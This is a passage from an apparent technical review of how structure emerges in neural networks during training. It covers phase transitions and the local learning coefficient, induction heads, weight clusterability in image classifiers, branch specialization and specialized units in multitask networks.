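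The model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by Elhage and co-authors. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, by letting the features' directions overlap. The model is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Here the input has six features and the narrow layer has two dimensions.

### Six features in two dimensions

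In the version that Chen and colleagues studied, only one of the six features is active at a time. It has a random value μ between 0 and 1, and the others are zero. The network's weights give each feature i an arrow W_i in the plane and a constant b_i, called a bias. When feature i is active, the output for feature j is

ReLU(μ W_i·W_j + b_j).

The loss is the squared difference between output and input, added up over the six features and averaged over inputs.

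The product W_i·W_j is zero when two arrows are at right angles and negative when the angle is wider. ReLU removes negative values, so features interfere only if their arrows are less than 90° apart. The network can therefore store four features perfectly, with arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a square, but then it cannot store the other two, each of which adds 0.056 to the loss.

Five arrows can form a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72° apart. The best length is then 1.17 and the best bias is −0.28. If a feature has the value 1, its own output is 1.17² − 0.28 = 1.09, and each neighbour's output is 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14 instead of zero. At a value of 0.5, the bias removes the interference completely, but the feature's own output is only 0.40. These errors add 0.013 to the loss for all five features together, much less than leaving one feature out would add.

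### From square to pentagon

Chen and colleagues trained the model with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting with the arrows close to a square. In some runs the loss stayed level for a long time, dropped suddenly and levelled off again. On each plateau the arrows formed a recognisable arrangement. The first three rows of the table show one such run, and the last row shows the arrangement with the lowest loss.

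| Arrangement | Features reproduced | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one output stuck at zero | 3 exactly | 0.153 | About 4.1 |
| Full square | 4 exactly | 0.104 | About 5.8 |
| Pentagon | 5 approximately | 0.069 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 6 approximately | 0.048 | 8.5 |

In the first row, the network also outputs a constant 1/12 for both features that have no arrow, and in the second row it does so for one of them. That constant is a feature's average value, since each feature is active a sixth of the time and averages one half when active. The values of λ for the two squares are estimates, and the second is especially uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1.5, while the other two values are exact.

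The gradient is zero at all of these arrangements, as it is at the saddle points of deep linear networks, so training slows down near them. Fewer than ten of the 30 runs jumped from one arrangement to another, even though Chen and colleagues had chosen the starting point to make jumps more likely. Another 400 runs, started from more varied weights, also settled on plateaus that matched the catalogued arrangements. Whenever a run jumped, its loss fell and its estimated λ rose.

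### What the local learning coefficient measures

In simple cases like the pentagon, λ is half the number of independent directions in which changing the network's adjustable values raises the loss. The network has 18 such values, with two coordinates for each of the six arrows and six biases. Rotating the whole pentagon leaves the loss unchanged, as does varying the unused sixth feature's two coordinates and bias within limits. That accounts for four directions. The other 14 raise the loss, so λ is 7. In the hexagon, changing the sixth arrow or its bias also raises the loss, so the number of directions rises to 17 and λ to 8.5.

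In general, λ is defined by how the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss shrinks as ε gets smaller. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, this volume is proportional to ε^λ. With a single weight w and a loss of w², these settings lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. The curvature at the bottom of this second valley is zero, as in a completely flat direction. Hoogland and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer λ to measures based on curvature.

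To estimate λ in a larger network, researchers start from a checkpoint, run a noisy form of gradient descent that keeps the weights nearby, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A larger rise means a higher λ. The theory assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore trust the ranking of the estimates more than their exact values. In the toy model, the weights sometimes moved to an arrangement with lower loss, which produced impossible negative estimates.

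### Why more data can favour a more complex solution

The volume definition explains the λ log n term in singular learning theory's free-energy formula. For n examples, the idealised Bayesian learner gives each setting of the weights a probability roughly proportional to e^(−nL), where L is the loss. Around any solution, only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the minimum contribute much. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so the solution's total probability is roughly proportional to e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives the formula:

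F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The second term penalises solutions that work only if many weights have precise values. If one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ 2 higher, the lower-loss solution becomes preferred once n passes about 1,460, where 0.01n equals 2 log n.

For the pentagon and hexagon, these two terms predict a switch at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also included the learner's initial preference for small weights, which penalizes the hexagon's longer arrows and moves the predicted switch to 601. They then sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution, using ten datasets for each value of n, and found that the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. The formula is strictly valid only for very large n, so this agreement is good evidence that it works in this model. The formula was unreliable below about 400 examples, where many samples were not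 close to any known arrangement.

With five features instead of six, the formula also correctly predicted that a square with a constant output for the fifth feature would never dominate. This arrangement has a lower loss than a plain square, but its higher λ outweighs that advantage when data are scarce, and the pentagon is better when data are plentiful.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

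The switch from pentagon to hexagon is a Bayesian phase transition that occurs as the amount of data grows. The jumps in SGD occur during training, with the number of examples fixed at 1,000. SGD follows one path and can get stuck, whereas Bayesian learning weighs all solutions at once. With 1,000 examples, it gives the hexagon more weight than the pentagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD jump from a pentagon to a hexagon. They acknowledge that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training, because a large barrier may separate the two solutions.

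They hypothesize that a Bayesian transition underlies every jump in training. For each of the eight kinds of jump they observed, they used the free-energy formula to check whether the Bayesian learner would switch between the same two arrangements as it received more data. The calculations supported this for six of the eight. In the other two cases, the switch would occur with so few examples that small errors in λ could change the answer.

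The comparison shows that SGD and the Bayesian learner favour the same set of arrangements. This is a substantial reply to the objection, but weaker evidence that the same process causes the transitions. Training tends to lower the loss, and in this model arrangements with lower loss usually have a higher λ, so most sudden drops in loss would fit the hypothesis whatever caused them.

### Induction heads and developmental stages

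Researchers had found a sudden internal change in language models before anyone tracked λ in them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and co-authors described attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again later, these heads make "Potter" more likely as the next word. The circuit needs two layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Potter" carries the information that "Harry" came before.
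2. When "Harry" appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position that carries this information and raises the probability of the token there, "Potter".

Olsson and co-authors found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they changed the architecture in a way that affected when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Disabling the heads in small trained models removed much of this ability. These interventions are stronger evidence that induction heads contribute to the ability than the shared timing alone.

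Hoogland and colleagues then looked for this change using λ. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on ordinary text and divided training into stages wherever the λ curve briefly levelled off. An earlier version of the study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reports the changes in loss and λ for one run.

| Steps | What changes in the model | Change in loss | Change in λ |
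|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learns which token tends to follow which | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common sequences of three and four tokens | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop | −0.18 | −1.6 |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form | −0.40 | +8.6 |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found | −0.34 | +1.8 |

Runs with other seeds divided into similar stages. Hoogland and colleagues set the stage boundaries from λ alone and measured separately what the model had learned in each stage, so the match between the two is informative, though not exact. Heads that later formed the induction circuit had already begun to read from and write to shared directions during the second stage, before the circuit was visible in their attention patterns or the model's predictions. In the last stage λ changed, but Hoogland and colleagues found no corresponding change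 in the model.

The third stage is a problem for the theory because both the loss and λ fell. A solution with lower loss and lower λ has a lower free energy for every n, so more data could not cause a switch to it unless smaller terms in the formula reverse the order. This stage therefore does not look like the Bayesian transitions in the toy model. Hoogland and colleagues call the fall in λ an open problem and suggest that interactions between heads may be involved.

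Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. λ fell during two long stages in which many weights in the model's normalisation layers shrank to zero. The output no longer depended on many of the other weights, which may explain part of the fall. The model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, so the simpler solution did not generalise better in every respect. They did not show in either model that changes in λ cause the changes in structure or behaviour.

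Hong and Hong's claim of a phase transition in their Shakespeare model has less support. It rests on shifts in word length and vocabulary, which are not independent, because both change when a model starts to spell real words. The shifts may mark a real improvement in spelling, but they do not identify any new structure inside the network.

### How attention heads become different

Because a single λ for the whole network cannot show which part is changing, Wang and colleagues estimated λ for one attention head at a time in the same kind of two-layer model, varying only that head's weights. The heads' λ curves were similar at first but separated into groups as training continued. Using only these curves, a standard clustering algorithm recovered the types that the researchers had identified from the heads' behaviour, including previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorise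 common token combinations.

The final λ values are also plausible as a measure of complexity. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as continuing a repeated sequence or matching brackets, had a low λ. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more token combinations had a higher λ.

Wang and colleagues then changed the text used to measure the loss. Two induction heads had almost the same λ on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher λ on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. To check, they disabled each head in turn and looked at the predictions that worsened most. These more often involved punctuation and special characters for the head with the higher λ on code, which confirmed that the two heads differed.

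Wang and colleagues used the same approach to look for heads that work together. They used text generated by a one-layer transformer as a source of simple patterns. From about the third stage onwards, λ on this text fell relative to λ on ordinary text in all the heads, which they interpret as a relative loss of information about simple token combinations. From this and other measurements, they proposed a previously unknown circuit in which heads in both layers work together to predict more complicated combinations. The loss of simpler structure may also help explain why the model's total λ fell in the third stage, but this is a conjecture.

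### When a training example matters most

If a network goes through stages, the same training example may be useful in one stage and harmful in another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* by measuring influence, which is how much the loss on one example would change if another example counted slightly more in training. They varied the network's weights around a checkpoint, as in estimates of λ, and recorded whether the losses on the two examples rose and fell together. If the losses did, training on one example should help with the other.

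The theory predicts that influence will peak during a transition. Suppose a Bayesian learner gives probability π to one solution and 1 − π to another. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences in loss between the two solutions on the first and second examples. The transition then adds

π(1 − π)·Δ₁·Δ₂

to the covariance of the two losses, a measure of how strongly they vary together. If both differences are 1, this term is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely and about 0.05 when one has a probability of 95%. Its size is greatest for the examples on which the solutions disagree most. If one solution is better on the first example and worse on the second, the term is negative and can turn a helpful influence into a harmful one.

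Lee and colleagues tested these predictions on a deep linear network like those Saxe and colleagues used to model category learning. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow". Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Influence peaked when the network's representations of two categories split apart. Retraining without "dog" gave similar curves, and leaving an example out for only a short period had the largest effect at the peak.

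The results for Pythia are less precise. Lee and colleagues looked at tokens that continue a sequence from earlier in the text, which induction heads help to predict. The influence of these tokens on one another started to grow at about step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then declined. Tigges and co-authors had earlier found a similar rise and decline in Pythia's induction circuit. This supports the claim that influence changes as the model develops, but the peak came long after the circuit started to form, so it seems to track the circuit's strength more than the moment of transition.

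Early in training, opening and closing brackets each helped the model predict the other, but this influence soon became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. In a separate experiment on a small language model, Lee and colleagues gave repeated sequences more weight during different parts of training. The extra weight sped up the formation of induction heads much more when applied as the circuit began to form than when applied earlier. They still regard the gap between Bayesian theory and the behaviour of SGD as the main theoretical problem.

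### Suppressing syntactic attention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), by Angelica Chen, Naomi Saphra and co-authors, describes another abrupt change, this time in BERT-style masked language models. Over a short period of training, some attention heads begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss falls steeply at the same time, and the model's grammatical abilities improve afterwards. Hoogland and colleagues note that two other measures of complexity, Fisher information and the number of dimensions the representations effectively occupy, also spike when this attention pattern appears.

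*Sudden Drops* tested whether the pattern matters by adding a penalty for attention between grammatically related words. Models trained with the penalty throughout did not develop normal grammatical abilities, which indicates that models need syntactic attention to acquire them. But models trained with the penalty only briefly ended up better than models trained normally. The paper suggests that syntactic attention competes with other useful ways of predicting words, which have more opportunity to develop while the penalty is in force. This benefit contrasts with the image experiments by Achille and co-authors, where temporary blur did lasting harm.

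## Image classifiers: clusters and specialised branches in the weights

A transformer's designers divide its attention layers into heads before training. Most layers of an image classifier have no such divisions, since every unit can connect to every unit in the next layer. Any structural modules have to arise in the connection strengths. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured whether training produces such modules.

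### From weights to clusters

The method treats a network as a graph. In a fully connected network, the points are the neurons, input pixels and outputs. Each weight is a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value. In a convolutional network, the points are channels, one for each detector. The strength of a link is the sum of the absolute values in the small grid of weights between two channels. The graph contains no information about the images or the network's activity.

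The score for a division of the graph into k groups is the normalised cut,

n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i),

where W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group X_i, and vol(X_i) is the total link strength of all its units. (A link inside the group counts twice in the volume, once for each end.) A lower cut means more clearly separated groups.

For example, a network might have two inputs, A and B, and two outputs, C and D. The links A–C and B–D have a strength of 0.9, while A–D and B–C have a strength of 0.1. Each unit's links add up to 1, so the group {A, C} has a volume of 2. The links leaving the group have a total strength of 0.2, so the ratio of that strength to the group's volume is 0.1. The group {B, D} has the same ratio, and the cut is the sum of the two, 0.2. If all four links had a strength of 0.5, the links leaving each group would have a total strength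 of 1, and the cut would be 1.0. No other division into two groups would then give a lower cut.

A network with a thousand neurons has far too many possible divisions to check them all. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds a good division but not necessarily the best one:

1. Put the link strengths in a matrix A and each unit's total link strength on the diagonal of a matrix D, then calculate D⁻¹(D − A).
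2. Find the k eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales. Each one has an entry for every unit, so together they give each unit k coordinates, and strongly linked units tend to have similar coordinates.
3. Sort the units into k groups with nearby coordinates.

They used 12 groups in their main experiments.

### Why shuffled weights are needed

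Comparing a trained network with untrained ones shows whether training lowered the cut, but training also makes the weights more unequal, which can lower the cut by itself. If you shuffle the weights of the four-unit network at random, a third of the arrangements again have a cut of 0.2, and in the rest the best cut is about 1.05. The low cut could therefore have arisen by chance from having two large weights and two small ones.

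Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer of every trained network 50 times and clustered each shuffled version. If a trained network has a lower cut than all 50 shuffled versions, its large weights are arranged in a way that separates the groups better than chance would.

### Results by type of network

Filan and colleagues trained the fully connected networks, which had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, on MNIST digits or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small pictures of clothing. After measuring the cut, they trained the networks further while pruning 90% of the weights, then measured it again. They trained some networks with dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step, and others with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights towards zero. The table gives averages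 over five runs, including some for VGG, the convolutional network.

| Network | Training | Untrained cut | Trained cut | Shuffled cut | Runs below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Standard | 10.2–10.4 | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Dropout | 10.2–10.4 | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning | 10.2–10.4 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
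| Fully connected, MNIST | Dropout and pruning | 10.2–10.4 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | L1 penalty and pruning | 10.2–10.4 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 8.45–8.63 | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 8.45–8.63 | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout and pruning | 8.45–8.63 | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Most of the fully connected networks became more clusterable, and both pruning and dropout increased clusterability. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), notes that one might expect dropout to have the opposite effect, because it encourages neurons to spread their weight over many inputs instead of relying on a few.

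However, the clusters are weak. Dividing the cut by 12 gives the chance that a connection leaves its group, if you choose a group at random and then choose one of its connections with probability proportional to its strength. This chance is about 86% in an untrained network, 84% after standard training, and 70% after training with dropout and pruning. The 2020 version describes even its pruned networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

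Either comparison can mislead without the other, as the L1 penalty shows. Training with the penalty placed the weights in a way that tied the groups together, since the same weights in random positions had a far lower cut. The trained network's cut was still slightly below the untrained range, which on its own would suggest a small gain in clusterability.

Filan and colleagues conclude that training did not increase clusterability in VGG without pruning. The evidence is mixed, since the average cut ended below the untrained range in three of the five unpruned settings, but only one of the 25 unpruned runs had a lower cut than all its shuffles. With pruning, VGG was reliably more clusterable than its shuffles only if it had trained with dropout. Standard practice for such networks includes dropout but not pruning.

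Pruning doesn't improve clustering in every architecture. In a smaller convolutional network trained on MNIST with an L2 penalty, the cut was 8.05 before pruning, compared with 10.25 for its shuffles. After pruning, it rose to 10.75, which was worse than the shuffles' 9.76.

Filan and colleagues also tested six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. Each network had a lower cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, and its cut was on average about 1% to 7% lower than theirs. They compared these networks only with shuffles, so the result shows that the weights are not arranged randomly, but it doesn't show how much training lowered the cut.

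The number of groups made little difference in fully connected networks, as long as there were more than two. Pruned networks were generally more clusterable than their shuffled versions with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none were with two.

### What produces the clusters

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they squeezed two MNIST digits side by side into one image. In one version, the images showed different examples of the same digit, and the network had to name it. In the other, the two digits were random, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so a 7 and an 8 had the label 5. For the addition task, it would make sense to process the left and right digits separately before combining them.

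After pruning, networks trained on the addition task had an average cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for shuffled versions of them. For networks trained on pairs of the same number, the averages were 8.92 and 9.04. With pictures of clothing, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was again larger for the addition task, but only slightly (0.41 against 0.35), and the addition networks had a higher cut than those trained on matching pairs. The experiment gives the idea some support, but the scores do not show whether the clusters correspond to the left and right halves of the image.

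In another experiment, Filan and colleagues mixed MNIST with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. If separate regions handled separate kinds of picture, the mixture should have produced more clusterable networks than either set alone. But in pruned networks trained without dropout, the cut was 7.36 for lines, 8.88 for digits, and in between for mixtures of the two, which is evidence against this kind of specialisation.

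In an appendix, the researchers tested whether clusters are just a by-product of many weight updates by training networks on random noise images with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and their cut before pruning stayed at the untrained level, even after 1,000 epochs. With 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised every label. Their cut fell to 10.09 before pruning and 8.75 after it, and each of the ten networks had a lower cut than all its shuffles. They were about as clusterable as the networks that learned digits. So clusters form when a network fits its data, even if the data has no meaningful parts.

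Clusters can also survive from the starting weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. They multiplied the starting weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, then trained as usual. On MNIST, the final cut after pruning was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with no loss of accuracy. The tags had nothing to do with digits, so even fairly clear clusters need not match parts of the task. A weaker version of the method had much less effect in convolutional networks.

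### Specialisation between branches

Some image classifiers are built with branches, which are parallel sequences of layers that receive no input from each other until their outputs are combined. AlexNet's first two layers are split into two branches because its designers trained it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, one branch learned to detect black-and-white edges, and the other learned to detect broad areas of colour.

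*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) reports the same split in retrained versions of AlexNet, in other architectures whose first layers are divided in two, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. In AlexNet's later layers, the pattern is too subtle to rule out chance. It is much clearer in InceptionV1, whose layers mostly have four branches of unequal size. In one layer, a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons contains all 30 detectors for curves and related shapes. If each detector had a one-in-five chance of being in that branch, the probability of finding all 30 there would be about 1 in 10²¹.

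This branch also has larger filters than its neighbours, which could suit curves. Voss and colleagues point out that the branch with the same filter size in the previous layer specialises in telling colour from black and white and has no curve detectors. Filter size alone would not explain why two similar layers differ.

Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop during training produces the specialisation. If the first half of a branch happens to have slightly more colour detectors, the second half can build more colour features from them, which makes colour detectors in the first half more useful. In the linear networks that Kleinman and co-authors studied, a small early lead also grew until one pathway had learned almost everything. But Voss and colleagues examined finished networks, so they did not observe the loop.

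Features seem to form groups even without branches, so the architecture does not seem to be the only cause of specialisation. Voss and colleagues took a version of InceptionV1 whose first two layers have no branches and applied a singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between those layers. The strongest pattern separated colour neurons from black-and-white ones, and the second appeared to separate fine detail from coarse. This suggested that four branches would divide features by both colour and detail, and a small network with four branches did roughly that. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) extends the finding to networks that generate images, where different branches handle features such as the eyes and mouth, lighting, and fur texture.

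Inception-V3, an ImageNet network, had the lowest cut of the six at 2.91, which Filan and colleagues attribute to its modular architecture. The shuffled versions, which keep the branches in place, averaged 2.94, so almost all of the network's apparent clusterability comes from its branched design and the range of weight sizes.

### Weight banding

The last convolutional layer of many image classifiers has a different kind of large-scale structure. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found horizontal stripes in this layer's weights. The weights change from the top of a filter to the bottom but hardly at all from left to right.

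Most of these networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each channel's activity across the image with a single average. This discards information about position, and Petrov and colleagues think the stripes are a learned way to preserve some of it. They trained a simplified network with various changes to test this:

- Without pooling, the stripes disappeared. The final layer then needed 49 times as many weights, and the network overfitted.
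- With pooling only from left to right, the stripes disappeared from the last convolutional layer but appeared in the one before it.
- With every training image turned on its side, the stripes became vertical.

They then retrained three well-known architectures, InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Rotating the images rotated the stripes in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19. Architecture therefore influences banding more than it influences branch specialisation, because one design choice usually determines whether the stripes appear. The direction of the stripes comes from the photographs, in which vertical position carries useful information.

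### Testing clusters for distinct functions

A cluster in the weights is a structural module, but it may not do a distinct job. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether such clusters are specialised in a range of image classifiers. They clustered each network's neurons using the weights, split the clusters by layer, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They repeated the tests with clusters based on correlations between neurons' activity.

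They looked for two signs that a group of neurons had a distinct function. A group is important if disabling it lowers the network's accuracy, and coherent if its neurons respond to the same features. To measure coherence, they generated an image to activate the whole group as strongly as possible, which should produce stronger activation if the neurons respond to similar features. They also checked whether disabling the group lowered accuracy much more on some classes than on others.

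The clusters included more highly important groups than chance would produce, but their groups were not always more important than random ones on average. Both can be true because Hod and colleagues use a statistic that gives most weight to extreme cases:

−(1/n) Σ ln p_i,

where p_i is near 0 if group i is more important than almost all its random counterparts and near 1 if it is less important. Random groups would average 0.98. Suppose that two of four groups have a p of 0.025 and the other two have 0.975. Their average is 0.5, exactly as chance predicts, but the statistic is 1.86. A few essential groups can therefore produce a strong result even if the others matter less than random groups do.

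The clusters were reliably more coherent than random groups, but only for features other than the class label, so clustering doesn't divide a classifier into separate parts for classes such as cats and lorries. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, likewise concludes that some of the groups clustering finds are important and coherent, but not all. These results don't establish that the clusters are functional modules.

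### Neuron graphs across epochs

Filan and colleagues compared untrained networks with trained ones before and after pruning, so their comparison does not show when the clusters form. Two studies follow graphs of neurons more closely through training, but the links in these graphs represent shared activity instead of weights. Two neurons in the same layer can be active together because they respond to the same part of an image, even though no weight connects them.

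In *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, Mostafa and Mondal (2021) saved fully connected classifiers at 20 evenly spaced points during training. For each class, they chose the 50 neurons with the highest average activity in a layer and linked pairs that were often unusually active on the same images. In the first layer of the MNIST network, the total number of neurons on only one digit's list rose from 110 to 156, although the count for two of the ten digits fell slightly.

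They then treated each class's neurons as a community and calculated modularity, the measure that Lu and co-authors applied to graphs of images. In most layers, modularity rose with training accuracy. Using a version of modularity that allows overlapping groups and weighted links, they found correlations with training accuracy on MNIST of 0.36 in the first hidden layer and 0.77 in the second. On CIFAR-10, the correlations were above 0.7 in four of the six layers, but only 0.02 in the last.

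The controls make this harder to interpret. For networks trained on randomly labelled digits, the correlations were −0.63 and 0.48 in the two layers. Those networks reached a final training accuracy of only about 12%, so there was little improvement for modularity to correlate with. Choosing neurons by class also builds the classes into the graph from the start. The study supports the idea that neurons become more selective as a classifier learns, but it provides little evidence on whether unsupervised clustering would find the same groups.

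In the more recent *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) claim that connectivity changes abruptly. They trained a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST and built a graph linking neurons whose activities were strongly correlated. Correlations appeared within about 10 steps, and by step 100 they linked neurons across much of the network. By step 200,000, the graph had become smaller and more compact. The loss fell quickly until about step 100 and more slowly afterwards. Connectivity peaked earlier with a higher learning rate, while batch size made little difference.

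Liu and Wang call this a second-order phase transition over training time. They compare it with percolation, in which adding random links to a graph suddenly joins most of its points into one large component. Several measures of connectivity peak together, and the peak appears with correlation thresholds from 0.5 upwards, which supports this reading.

But the transition becomes weaker as the network grows. Small networks, with up to 400 neurons, lose many of their links after the peak, whereas large ones keep an extensive graph until the end. Liu and Wang suggest this is because larger networks can use more of their neurons at once. Under the test that Bi and co-authors proposed, a true phase transition must sharpen with size. The early burst of correlation in small networks may therefore be real but not a phase transition in the physicist's sense, and it may not occur at all in a network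 as large as a modern language model.

### Clustering the weights of a language model

None of these studies clustered the weights of a language model, so they don't show whether training makes those weights more clusterable. Filan and colleagues limited their conclusions to image classifiers and explicitly left other domains open.

Their measurement would be simplest to repeat in the blocks of a transformer that process each position separately, since these usually consist of fully connected layers. Clustering a whole transformer would be harder because of its shortcut connections. Hod and colleagues faced a similar problem in residual image classifiers and treated a unit that feeds several layers as several separate neurons. The results on VGG are a reason to measure unpruned language models, since a cluster that appears only after pruning would reveal little about ordinary training. Researchers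 could also use Pythia's public checkpoints to follow the cut throughout a training run. Finding groups of neurons with specialised functions in a transformer would not settle whether its weights form clusters, because even in image classifiers, function only partly follows the clusters in the weights.

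## Networks trained on several tasks: units that specialise

Studies of networks that learn several tasks start with tasks known to differ and look for the units or weights that each one needs. These groups are candidates for functional modules, whether or not the weights also form clusters. Clustering a network's weights, by contrast, produces groups of units whose functions researchers then have to work out.

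### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

In 2019, Yang and co-authors trained recurrent networks with 256 units on 20 tasks, most of them common in animal experiments. In the simplest, the network responds in the direction of a stimulus. In the "anti" tasks it responds in the opposite direction, and in the decision tasks it picks the stronger of two stimuli. Other tasks require it to remember a stimulus during a delay or judge whether two stimuli match. A separate input indicates which task to perform. The tasks came in random order during training.

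Their measure of specialisation, task variance, is how much a unit's activity varies across the different stimuli of one task. A unit that responds identically to every stimulus has a task variance of zero and carries no information about them. For a pair of tasks A and B, the measure gives each unit a score of

(TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B)),

which is 1 if its activity varies only in task A and −1 if it varies only in task B. Comparing an anti task with a decision task, Yang and co-authors found many units near each extreme and few in between.

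The researchers grouped units with similar task variances across all 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters in their example network. Because a unit can carry information that the network never uses, they also disabled each cluster in turn to see which tasks it affected. One cluster was specialised for the anti tasks, and two others were each specialised for decisions about one kind of stimulus. Another served both ordinary decisions and comparisons across a delay. The clusters therefore corresponded to processes shared by several tasks rather than to single tasks.

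Whether clusters appeared depended mostly on the activation function. Yang and co-authors trained 256 networks with different settings and counted the clusters in those that learned every task. More than 80% of the networks using functions that keep growing for large inputs, such as ReLU, had over five clusters. About 80% of those using functions that level off, such as tanh, had two, the fewest the algorithm allowed. Yang and co-authors could not explain the difference.

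Networks that learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protects earlier learning, had more units with mixed roles than networks that learned all the tasks together. These units also resembled neurons recorded in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys more closely than the units of the jointly trained networks did.

### Face-selective units before training

The human brain processes faces and objects in partly separate regions, which makes them a natural pair of tasks for studying specialisation in vision. *A tale of two lexica* describes a 2022 experiment in which Dobs and co-authors trained one network on faces and another, with the same architecture, on objects. Each network did worse than the other on the task it had not been trained for, so features that suit one task are not ideal for the other. Dobs and co-authors also trained a single convolutional network on both tasks, then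 removed filters to find out which ones each task needed, and found that the tasks had become segregated within the network. *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* (Han and Sereno, 2024) cites this result as evidence that specialisation can arise without separate pathways.

Removing filters is a stronger test than looking for units that respond to faces, because such units exist before training. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. Of the 43,264 units in its fifth convolutional layer, an average of 250 responded significantly more to faces (p < 0.001), with a standard deviation of 63 across 100 random networks. If the units were independent, about 43 would pass that threshold by chance. The preference also held for faces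 that the researchers had not used to select the units, so most of it was probably real.

The untrained networks also had units that preferred objects other than faces. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* cites a similar finding for units that respond to the number of items in an image. Researchers therefore need to compare the number of selective units in a trained network with the number before training.

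Being able to read information from a network is also weak evidence of specialisation. Han and Sereno trained networks only to identify objects, but a decoder could still read the objects' location and orientation from these networks.

### Learning which weights a function needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for specialised weights instead of specialised units. They compare a unit to a wire, which two functions can share even if they compute with different weights. Their method freezes a trained network and learns a mask, a list that marks each weight as kept or removed. At first, every weight has a 90% chance of being kept. The masked network then processes examples of one function, such as addition, and gradient descent adjusts the chances to reduce its errors. A penalty on keeping weights removes those that the function doesn't need.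 The remaining weights keep their trained values, because rescaling them might create a new function instead of finding an existing one.

Csordás and colleagues then compared the masks for different functions, using two measures of overlap because one function may need more weights than another. If addition needs 100 weights and multiplication needs those 100 plus 280 more, the shared weights are 26% of all the weights that either function needs, but 100% of those that addition needs.

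In one experiment, a network learned to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The weights needed for each operation overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers, which indicates some specialisation. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feedforward network kept only the weights for one operation, it tended to carry out that operation even when instructed to do the other. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control its memory, tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

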